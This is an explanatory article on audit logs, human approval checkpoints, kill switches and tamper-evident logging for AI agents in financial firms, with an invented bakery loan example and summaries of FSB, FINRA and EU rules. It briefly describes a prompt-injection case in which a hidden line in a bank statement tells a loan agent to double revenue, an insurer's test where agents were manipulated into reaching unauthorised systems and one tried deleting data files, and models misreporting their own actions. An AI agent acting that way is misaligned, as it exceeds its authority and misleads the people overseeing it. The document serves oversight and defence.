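# Audit logs, explanation tools and human checkpoints for AI agents in finance

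## What financial AI agents do and which controls surround them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. For example, a system that reads a mortgage application, looks up the applicant's credit history, requests a missing payslip and then books the loan is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about mortgage rates is not. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one instead of following a fixed sequence. Older automation in finance, such as a rule that blocks card payments from certain countries, does only what a programmer specified for each case.

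The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses much the same definition. The June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently.

Banks, brokers, insurers and payment firms use several kinds of control on AI agents. An audit log records, in time order, what an agent received, what it did and which permissions it held. Explanation tools try to show why a model produced a particular score or decision. Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with an expected pattern and raises an alert when they differ. At a human checkpoint, the agent cannot continue until an authorised person has decided. A kill switch halts the agent or restricts what it may do. Afterwards,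 people at the firm who did not build the agent carry out an internal review, and a supervisor, an auditor or an outside assessor carries out an external one.

### One run of a loan agent

To see where each control acts, suppose a lender's agent handles 2,000 small-business loan applications a day. It calls a credit-scoring model, sets the terms and pays out the money. Loans above $25,000, a tenth of the total, need a person's approval. A bakery applies for $48,000. One run is everything the agent does on that application, from the request to the final outcome.

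The run begins when the application form, bank statements and tax return arrive. The lender's software gives the run an identifier and writes the first log entry, which contains the documents, the agent's instructions and its permissions. The agent calculates the bakery's monthly revenue from the bank statements. It then makes a tool call (a request to another system) to ask a credit bureau for the bakery's existing debts. The log includes both the query and the reply.

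Anomaly detection software monitors the agent while it works. An ordinary application might take a dozen queries, all about the applicant. If the agent opens other customers' records or makes four hundred queries, the software raises an alert. An operator can then use the kill switch to stop the run or to revoke only the agent's access to payments.

Next the agent sends the bakery's figures to the credit-scoring model, a separate statistical model that estimates how likely the borrower is to default. A feature-attribution tool can assign a share of the score to each input, such as a short trading history or existing debt. The agent's written reasoning, the text in which the language model works through the task before it acts, explains why it offered these terms. The score and the offer come from different systems, so an explanation of one does not explain the other, and either explanation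 may be wrong about what produced the result.

The agent chooses a five-year loan. Because $48,000 is over the limit, the payment system blocks the agent's instruction until a loan officer approves it. The officer reviews the application, the score and the proposed terms, and can approve the terms, change them or turn the bakery down. Once the officer approves, the agent sends the payment instruction and the payment system transfers the money. After that, the kill switch can stop the next payment but cannot reverse this one.

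Weeks or months later, an internal reviewer or outside examiner may pull the bakery's file. By then, either one depends almost entirely on the log.

A $12,000 loan from the same invented lender follows the same steps, except that no loan officer is involved. Anomaly detection and the kill switch are the only remaining controls that can act before the lender sends the money.

### Four levels of authority

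The lender could give the same agent much less freedom. An agent that *assists* gathers and drafts material, and a person makes the decision. An agent that *recommends* also proposes the decision, but a person carries it out, and the agent has no access to the system that moves money or places orders. An agent that *acts with approval* has that access but can use it only after a person agrees. An agent that *acts alone* needs no approval as long as it stays within its limits.

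| Authority | Lending | Money-laundering checks | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Extracts figures from a firm's accounts and drafts a credit summary | Gathers a customer's transactions into a case narrative | Compares hedging strategies across market data |
| Recommend | Proposes a decision and terms, which a loan officer enters | Proposes that an investigator close or escalate an alert | Proposes an order, which a trader places |
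| Act with approval | Pays out after a loan officer releases the loan | Freezes an account after an investigator agrees | Sends a prepared order after a trader confirms it |
| Act alone | Pays out loans below a fixed amount | Closes low-risk alerts | Places and cancels orders within position limits |

One agent can operate at two levels of autonomy at once. The invented lender's agent needs approval to act on the bakery's $48,000 but acts alone on the $12,000.

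The model makes the same mistakes at every level of authority, but with more authority, a mistake gets further before a person sees it. If the invented agent misreads revenue in one application out of a hundred, it makes 20 such mistakes a day. When it only assists, loan officers see all 20 wrong figures and may or may not notice the errors. Under the $25,000 rule, if the errors are spread evenly across applications, about 18 of the 20 are in applications that no person reviews, and each of those that the agent approves leads to a payment.

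The FSB draft describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" to extract data from small firms' financial documents and draft the credit narrative. The draft gives the tool's extraction accuracy only as over 80%, so up to one in five items could be wrong. The tool is still useful because a credit approver reads the result. Approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and a preliminary credit proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. If the true accuracy is near 80%, connecting the tool to the payment system would be reckless.

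Long tasks add to the problem. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 300 steps has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. Many errors are harmless and an agent may correct some of its own, so the share of runs that end badly should be well under the remaining 26%. But when an agent acts alone, an early error can carry through to the payment, because the agent doesn't hand its work to a person first, as an assistant does.

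Some people will also try to make the agent fail through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads. A dishonest applicant might hide a line of text in a bank statement telling the agent to double the revenue figure. If the AI only summarises the application, a loan officer may catch the error, but if the agent pays out loans alone, the attacker gets the loan. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a milder case from the FSB's final text, in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

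A firm has to limit an agent's access to data as well as its authority to act. According to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that does not set policy, the consequences of using an agent depend on its access and the controls around it as well as on the model's capability. An assistant that can read every customer's file can leak those files even if it never makes a payment. Restricting an agent to recommendations therefore addresses the payment risk but not the data risk, unless the firm also cuts the agent's access. The FSB draft recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

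The main reason not to keep every agent at the level of assistant is the labour required. If a loan officer at the invented lender needs ten minutes per file, the day's 2,000 files take 333 hours, or about 42 officers working full time. The 200 files above the limit take a little over four officers. According to the FSB draft, as firms use more agents, it becomes impractical for people to monitor the agents' decisions in real time.

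### Agents in use and agents announced

Firms have reasons to call a product an agent even if it doesn't act on its own, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be somewhat skeptical of claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition and no settled way to measure the return.

The case studies in the FSB draft are better evidence than a press release because they usually describe what the system does and who signs off. However, the FSB does not name the institutions, so outsiders cannot check the figures, which presumably come from the firms.

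The clearest example of a working agent comes from a large internationally active bank. The bank already had software that monitored more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments, and its digital channels. In three months, its own staff built an agent on top of this software that continuously looks for new fraud patterns, assesses their severity and writes detection rules to intercept them, all without human involvement. The bank's fraud analytics team must review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. In the terms used above, the agent recommends, or acts with approval if it installs the approved rules itself.

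The bank says the agent helped write or revise three quarters of its rules against card fraud. It also gives the agent part of the credit for a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses between the first half of its 2025 financial year and the first half of 2026. Fraud losses rise and fall for many reasons, so comparing two half-years cannot isolate the agent's contribution. A fraud analyst's approval also has wider effects than the loan officer's approval in the bakery case, which releases a single loan. An approved fraud rule applies to every payment it matches, so a careless approval could block many honest customers.

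A large insurer has automated another narrow task, the quick preliminary assessment of clients. Its underwriters receive about 4,000 emails a month requesting one. An AI system now reads each email and drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds. Simple cases used to take a business day and complex ones two or three. The underwriting team still reviews the drafts.

One global bank has piloted a system that prepares insights and proposals for its corporate relationship managers. The bank reports about half the preparation time and around three times more client dialogue. The figure of roughly 3,500 managers given with these results is its forecast for a rollout in the 2026 financial year.

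There is little evidence that financial firms give agents the highest level of authority. As of June, the FSB had found little sign of generative AI trading fully on its own, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare execution instructions. Banks were also more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in the front office than for operations and risk management. These findings may already be out of date. When the FSB issued its final text in October, it cited financial institutions' growing interest in agents as one reason for strengthening the guidance.

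### What supervisors have published

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its 2026 oversight report, issued in December 2025, has a new separate section on generative AI (FINRA, 2025). This was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Two of these risks are that an agent may act beyond what its user intended and that it may unintentionally use or disclose sensitive information (Deschamps Marquis, *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*).

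The report offers guidance on meeting existing duties, and FINRA presents it as a resource for strengthening firms' compliance programmes. Brokers must already have written supervisory procedures. In DLA Piper's (2025) reading, FINRA expects a firm to use at least some human oversight, modified quality testing, or both if it wants to show that its procedures are reasonably designed for generative AI. FINRA's wording on agents is softer. It lists steps that firms "may want to consider" and observes that monitoring agents may raise new supervisory questions. FINRA was still gathering information the following month. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, described early uses of agents and invited firms to explain their own approach.

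The FSB's guidance goes into more detail and covers all types of financial institution. The FSB published the draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October. The guidance contains twelve practices. Four are on governing AI across a firm, and the other eight are on managing individual systems and include explainability, performance monitoring, human oversight and cyber security.

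The FSB draft discusses agents mostly under human oversight. For agents that execute financial transactions, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, an audit trail, and limits on direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the payment. It also suggests that firms record an agent's intermediate steps, including its reasoning at each decision point and the data and tools it used, and look for signs that it is querying more than its task requires. Its kill switches range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. The draft also recommends monitoring human reviewers, since a person who approves every recommendation unchanged may be rubber-stamping. The invented lender is fairly permissive by comparison, because its agent sends payment instructions itself, even for the bakery's loan, while the draft's stricter option would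 leave that step to a person.

The final text is firmer on agents than the draft. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says it calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and newly recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already advised firms to define which actions need approval, so the final text mainly adds emphasis and precision. According to DIGIT, the revisions also added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The recommendation on triggers is still relevant to the invented lender, whose only trigger is the size of the loan, which is clear but tracks risk loosely. A $24,000 loan to a company that registered last week needs no approval, while a $48,000 loan to a bakery that has repaid three earlier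 loans does.

The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms, as they use more agents, adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical value, because an agent should have equivalents of an employee's identity, manager and defined access rights. In the final text, the FSB instead cautions that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals a firm gives them in unexpected ways. That seems the better starting point, because much of a firm's control over its staff depends on things such as training, professional reputation and fear of dismissal, and it's doubtful that any of these carries over to software. When a lender runs one agent on 2,000 applications a day, the same misunderstanding can also affect many files at once, which rarely happens when a department of loan officers decides them separately.

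The twelve practices are not binding, because the FSB has no power to create legal obligations. It describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks, so a small lender may reasonably apply fewer of them than a global bank. National supervisors can still assess firms against the list, and a firm that adopts every practice must still comply with local law.

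## What an agent's audit log records

An audit log has one entry for each event in a run. A reviewer may not read the entries until a year later, when the loan officer has forgotten the case and the lender has replaced some of its software. Each entry therefore needs enough detail for the reviewer to answer questions that nobody raised at the time.

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
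| Run and step identifiers | Which entries belong to this application, and which step started which? |
| Time | Did the officer approve the loan before the payment or after it? |
| Agent identity | Which of the lender's agents did this? |
| Authority | For which customer or employee was the agent acting, and with what permission? |
| Versions of the model, prompt and policy | Had the lender changed anything since it decided a similar case differently? |
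| Inputs retrieved | What information did the agent have, and was it up to date? |
| Tool call, with its arguments and result | What exactly did the agent ask another system to do, and what came back? |
| Rule checks | Which limits did the software apply, and did the loan pass? |
| Approvals | Who agreed, to what, and on what information? |
| Outcome | Did the money move, and to which account? |

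Some developers leave times and approvals out of their agents' logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through a monitor that checks the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. A rule such as "no payment above $25,000 before an officer approves it" depends on both, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Banks don't publish their agents' logs, so outsiders can't tell whether those have the same gaps.

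An approval needs its own entry in the log, because an email is easy to lose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an entry with the name of the person who decided, the reason, what the approval covers, any conditions and links to the supporting documents. Shah and Kathrotia's format adds a count of how many times the agent has used the approval. For the bakery's loan the count should be one, and a count of two would mean the agent had paid out twice on the same approval.

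The authority field, which is easy to get wrong, has to name the person behind the request and the permission the agent was using. Suppose an entry shows that the loan agent opened a customer's tax return. The customer may have applied for a loan, or a curious employee may have asked the agent to look, and the tool call would be the same. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, cites research showing that conventional logs may be unable to distinguish such cases, because different grants of authority can leave identical traces.

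Version numbers link a run to decisions that people at the firm made long before it. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model answered, with which prompt templates and settings, and who approved the release. In many firms that information is scattered across configuration files, testing tools and email threads. The log that Ojewale and colleagues describe brings it together. A lender also needs a record of the steps of an agent's run, such as tool calls and retries. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that Ojewale and colleagues' log follows the life of a model (training, release, monitoring) and not these steps.

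*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists the minimum evidence for documents that an agent looks up: the query, the identity of whoever made it, the decision on whether they had access, and the identifier and version of each source. The version matters because an agent can follow a lending policy exactly and still be wrong if it retrieved last year's edition.

A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of security in open agent systems, includes the version of the policy that authorised a tool call and a digital fingerprint of the information behind that decision. The policy version matters because rules change. If the invented lender had raised its approval limit from $20,000 to $25,000 in March, a reviewer could use the recorded version to see that a $22,000 loan in February should have gone to an officer.

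The software around the model should write these entries, because a language model can misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia take this approach and store the entries where the agent cannot change them.

### How entries link into a tree

Most runs involve more than one program. Suppose the loan agent hands the bakery's bank statements to a second agent that only reads documents. The log then has to connect the work of two agents, a credit bureau, a scoring model, a payment system and a loan officer. To make this possible, every entry contains the run's identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. The main entries for the $48,000 application might look like this, with all details invented.

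| Entry | Parent | Time | Who or what acted | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:14:02 | Lender's software | Opens the run; lists the documents, the agent's permissions, and the versions of the model, prompt and lending policy |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:06 | Loan agent | Asks the document agent for the bakery's monthly revenue |
| 3 | 2 | 09:14:21 | Document agent | Reads twelve bank statements and returns $31,400 |
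| 4 | 1 | 09:14:25 | Loan agent | Asks the credit bureau about existing debts; the reply is $22,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:31 | Loan agent | Sends the figures to the scoring model; the reply is a 4% chance of default |
| 6 | 1 | 09:14:48 | Payment system | Blocks the agent's instruction to pay $48,000, because the policy requires approval above $25,000 |
| 7 | 6 | 11:32:10 | Loan officer | Approves the five-year loan unchanged, after six minutes in the file |
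| 8 | 1 | 11:32:14 | Loan agent | Sends the payment instruction, citing the approval in entry 7; the payment system confirms the transfer |

Parent links show which step started which, but they don't show where a figure came from. The scoring model in entry 5 used the revenue from entry 3, yet no parent link connects the two. Shah and Kathrotia solve this by listing the identifiers of each step's inputs and outputs in its entry, so that an investigator can trace the $31,400 from the bank statements to the score.

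Many firms build such trees with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. It calls each timed step a span and the whole tree a trace. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of steps and their fields, so that software from different vendors can produce one readable trace. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span covers a call to an agent. Its fields include the agent's identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier. Separate fields record which model the software requested and which one responded, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to a specific release such as "gpt-4-0613". A `chat` span covers one call to a language model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call.

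Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, advises that when one agent calls another, the calling agent should write the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent should write its model and tool spans under its own name. In the bakery's run, the loan agent would write entry 2 and the document agent entry 3, so a reviewer could see exactly where one agent handed work to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that entries for these handovers also include the permissions the calling agent passed on.

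A common web standard lets one company's service pass the run's identifier to another's, but both must use it. If the credit bureau doesn't, the lender's tree stops at the bureau's reply. When several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping their logs coherent.

With its default settings, standard OpenTelemetry software will leave important details out of a lender's audit log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional, and by default it leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. For entry 8, the log would show the name of the payment tool, the time and any error, but not the amount or the recipient's account. The published fields for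 agent and tool spans also don't cover approvals or rule checks, so the lender has to add its own. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for an engineer studying response times but leaves a reviewer with no trace of a case outside the sample.

The conventions are also still changing. In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository, where they have the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a vendor of AI infrastructure, there had been no official release as of 21 August. The current version also has standard names for planning steps and for workflows that combine several agents. A lender that keeps logs for years should store the version of the conventions with each entry, or later staff may misread the fields.

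### Outputs, actions or the whole process

Firms differ in how much of an agent's run they log. Suppose the bakery stops paying after fourteen months, and a reviewer at the lender finds that the bakery's true monthly revenue was $15,700, half the figure in the file.

A log of outputs contains only the final result, a five-year loan of $48,000. The reviewer can count how many similar loans failed and compare approval rates between groups of applicants. This can reveal a pattern, but not what went wrong with this loan.

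A log of actions adds the tool calls, their arguments and their results. The reviewer can see that the document agent returned $31,400 before the loan agent contacted the scoring model. The scoring model therefore used a wrong number, and so did the officer if the file contained the same figure. The reviewer can also confirm that approval came before payment. However, the document agent may have counted a transfer between the bakery's own accounts as income, or the applicant may have hidden an instruction in a statement, and the logged actions would look the same in either case.

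A log of the whole process also contains the text that each model received and produced, so the reviewer can search the statements for hidden instructions and check which figures the document agent added up. If the log includes the officer's screen, the reviewer can tell whether the officer saw the statements or only a summary.

Logging the process is more useful on long runs, because an agent has limited room for text and its software periodically condenses earlier material into a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this step kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. If a summary drops the instruction "no loans over three years to firms under two years old" and the agent then approves such a loan, a log of actions will show only that the loan broke the policy. The lender needs a log of the process to find where the instruction disappeared and to know that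 it should fix the summarising step rather than retrain or replace the model.

Shah and Kathrotia designed a log that records what passes between an agent's working text, its history, its long-term memory and outside systems. They tested it on 240 runs with planted faults. The log showed the causes of failures, as well as violations that did not show up in logs of tool calls alone. The result supports fuller logging, but Shah and Kathrotia also designed the test, and real failures may not resemble the planted ones.

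A full record doesn't make the cause of a failure easy to find, either. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three initial methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Later methods may well do better. Ojewale and colleagues make the more basic point that a log can establish the order of events without establishing that one caused another.

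Some of this information must be logged as the agent works because it can't be recovered later. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from saved states and lists of actions. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. Rejected plans are easy to save if the model writes them down, but influence is harder to record because the model's own account of it may be wrong.

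### Storage, privacy and access

Storage is a small part of an audit log's cost. If the invented lender's 2,000 daily runs each produce 40 entries of 2 kilobytes, the log grows by 160 megabytes a day. Over six years that comes to about 350 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Two kilobytes is enough for identifiers, amounts and times, but not for everything a model reads. Software typically resends a language model's whole working text with each call. If 15 of the 40 entries are model calls with 200 kilobytes of text each, storing all of that text adds 3 megabytes to every run and about 13 terabytes over six years. A lender of this size can afford that, but most of the text is repeated, so the lender can instead store each document once and put a reference to it in the entries. OpenTelemetry recommends this approach for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

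Personal data is a harder problem because the bakery's bank statements name its staff, its suppliers and perhaps some of its customers, none of whom applied for a loan. A log of the whole process copies their details into records that the lender may keep for years. European data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so a lender there cannot log everything and keep it forever.

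*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that always collects usage figures but stores prompts, responses and tool arguments only if the user opts in. Each span records the user's choice, and the platform removes this text from any trace without consent. A lender could hardly copy this in full, because a dishonest applicant would refuse consent. It has to keep the amount, the recipient and the approval for every loan, whatever the customer prefers.

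It is better for a lender to store the log separately from the documents. The log entries contain references and fingerprints, while the statements are kept in an encrypted store with stricter access and their own deletion dates. Short identifiers need more than a plain fingerprint. A ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, so an attacker could compute the fingerprint of every one and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest fingerprints that also depend on a secret key, which prevents this attack as long as the key stays secret.

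Once the lender erases the statements, however, a reviewer can no longer check them for hidden instructions. Ojewale and colleagues favour metadata over raw text and advise firms to redact logs. That is sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but for an agent that pays out money, redacting the documents too early could destroy the best evidence of fraud. The lender might reasonably keep them until the loan is repaid or any dispute ends, where the law allows.

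Trade secrets create a similar conflict with outsiders. The lender's prompts may contain its lending criteria, and a model vendor may refuse to disclose how its system works. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a firm publish a signed reference to each record, plus a few harmless details such as the model version. An outside auditor can then check that the record exists and matches its fingerprint without reading it, but cannot judge its content. If the lender used a prompt to tell the agent to avoid certain neighbourhoods, the auditor could confirm only that the lender had preserved the prompt.

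Within the firm, different staff need different parts of the log. An engineer fixing a slow tool needs times and error codes, but not a baker's tax return. A reviewer investigating a complaint needs the whole run. Ojewale and colleagues recommend also recording who reads which evidence in the log, and when. They warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. Entry 7, for example, shows that the loan officer spent six minutes on the file. That figure can help show whether officers read what they approve, but a manager could also use it to press them to work faster.

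### What the law requires

In the United States, the most detailed rules apply to brokers. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep most types of required records for three or six years. Brokers that stored these records electronically used to need a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have also been allowed to use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, the identity of the person responsible where applicable, and enough information to recreate the original record.

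The SEC's term "audit trail" is misleading here because it refers to a history of changes to a stored record, whereas an agent's audit log records the agent's work. A broker could keep an agent's order and every later edit to it without having any record of how the agent arrived at the order.

FINRA Rule 4511 requires brokers to make and preserve the records that FINRA and SEC rules call for, in a format that complies with Rule 17a-4. Brokers must keep FINRA records for at least six years if no other rule sets a period. Neither rule applies to the invented lender, which is not a broker and keeps its loan files under lending and banking law.

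Neither rule mentions prompts or an agent's intermediate steps. A broker must keep a record of each order, including its terms and times, even if an agent placed it. That record doesn't have to include the news stories the agent read or the trades it considered and rejected. Rule 17a-4 also covers communications relating to the firm's business, including internal memoranda, but it doesn't specify whether prompts or messages between agents count as communications, so a cautious broker would keep both.

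Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover logs for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the firm that uses the system. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

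These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three logging articles.

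The Act's high-risk category for credit covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. If the invented lender operated in the EU, the category would probably cover a loan to a baker trading under her own name but not the same loan to a limited company. The lender would be wise to log both the same way, since its agent follows the same steps for each.

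Article 12 also states the purposes of logging instead of listing the fields to record. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring and does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or tool calls. A provider could argue that the high-risk system is only the scoring model, and log the score and its inputs but not the agent that gathered those inputs and chose the terms. That log would miss the bakery's problem, because the error arose before the scoring model received anything.

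The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If the lender rents its language model from a vendor, some records of the model's work may exist only on the vendor's servers, and Article 26 does not require the lender to keep those. The lender's contract can require the vendor to pass on the records or preserve them for an agreed period. Six months would be too short for the bakery, which stopped paying in month fourteen of a five-year loan.

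## How an auditor can tell that a log is complete and unaltered

Suppose an auditor opens the bakery's file in month fourteen, and the log shows that the loan officer approved the loan at 11:32 and the payment went out four seconds later. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone has altered the log since the software wrote it, whether entries are missing, and whether the entries were true when they were recorded. An employee could have added the approval last week. The agent could have sent a second payment that never reached the log, or the software could have recorded an approval that nobody gave.

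*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) points out that most of the engineering around logs deals with changes to recorded entries. Missing and false entries need other methods.

| Technique | Was an entry changed? | Is an entry missing? | Was the entry true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain: each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before | Yes, if an outsider holds a later fingerprint | Only if it was once in the chain | No |
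| Signature with the log writer's secret key | Yes, unless the culprit has the key | Only if it was once in the signed log | No |
| Outside time-stamp or write-once storage | Yes, for entries stored or stamped before the change | Only if the entry was stored or stamped | No |
| Second record, written by a separate system | Yes, by comparison | Yes, if every action passes through that system | In part |

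### Hash chains

A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short number that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint whether the data is a single word or a whole tax return. If the data changes at all, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

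hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is entry number i written in a fixed format, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this invented example uses a simpler calculation. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the loan amount and dividing by 997. The starting value is 1. Someone at the lender later changes the recorded amount of a loan from $48,000 to $18,000 to make it look as if it didn't need approval.

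| Entry | Loan paid | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint the auditor computes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | $48,000, changed to $18,000 | 604 | 514 |
| 3 | $9,000 | 85 | 182 |

The auditor computes 514 for entry 2 but finds 604 in the log, so something is wrong. If the culprit also replaces 604 with 514, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every later fingerprint. A computer can do that in seconds, and the finished chain will pass every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, acknowledges that if someone with full access rewrites the whole log, only a fingerprint kept elsewhere can reveal it. In the example, an auditor who had written down the number 85 would detect the change.

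(The toy method has another weakness, since a loan of $48,997 gives the same fingerprint as one of $48,000. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so a forger can't find a match by trial and error.)

A lender can still erase the documents behind its log entries without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers only fingerprints of the sensitive material, so an auditor can verify the chain even after that material is erased.

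### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against a hash chain is slow, because the auditor has to process every later entry up to the last fingerprint that an outsider holds. The invented lender's 2,000 daily runs produce 80,000 entries. To check only the bakery's payment, an auditor might have to process most of a day's log, including other customers' loans.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check that an entry belongs to the log without seeing the other entries. For the eight entries of the bakery's run, the software computes a fingerprint of each entry, joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. Repeating this reduces the eight fingerprints to four, then two, then one, called the root, which depends on all eight entries. To prove that entry 8, the payment, belongs to the tree, the lender gives the auditor that entry and three fingerprints: the one for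 entry 7, the joint one for entries 5 and 6, and the joint one for entries 1 to 4. The auditor computes the fingerprint of entry 8, combines it with those three in turn, and checks that the result equals the root.

Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by only one fingerprint. A day's log of 80,000 entries falls between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072), so a proof takes 17 fingerprints, or 544 bytes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* defines a version of the tree for public logs of website certificates. In that version, proofs for the day's last 14,464 entries would need fewer fingerprints.

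An auditor can use the same tree to check that the lender has only added entries to the log. An auditor who received the root at noon can ask at midnight for a consistency proof, a set of at most 18 fingerprints from which the auditor can compute both roots. If the lender has changed or removed any entry from before noon, it can't produce this proof.

### Signatures, time-stamps and write-once storage

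All of this assumes that the auditor has the right root. To help confirm this, the logging software signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But a signature doesn't prove when the software signed the root, or that it signed only one version. Whoever holds the secret key can write a different history and sign that too. Laurie and colleagues warn of a related trick, in which a dishonest log operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

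The lender sends the root to an outside time-stamping service, which returns a signed statement that the root existed at that time, without seeing the loans. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, obtains such stamps at regular intervals. Its target version would use a service qualified under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and related services, so the stamped records would be legally presumed unaltered. Once the service has stamped the root that covers the bakery's loan, anyone who changes the amount will cause a mismatch with the stamped root.

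A dishonest administrator could still delete entries written since the last stamp without being noticed. In Shaw's tests, the system's own signed checkpoints left up to several hundred of the newest events uncovered at a time. Stamping more often reduces the number of entries at risk.

The lender can also keep its roots, or the whole log, in write-once storage, where files can't be overwritten or deleted before a set date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A lender that wants to convince a sceptical auditor should therefore send its roots (32 bytes a day for a daily root) to someone it doesn't control, such as the auditor.

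### Finding entries that are missing

An auditor can detect an entry removed from the middle of a chain because the next fingerprint no longer matches. But a chain that has lost only its newest entries still verifies. In Shaw's example, an agent refunds $450 just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The customer has the money, but nothing in the log shows that the refund entry is missing.

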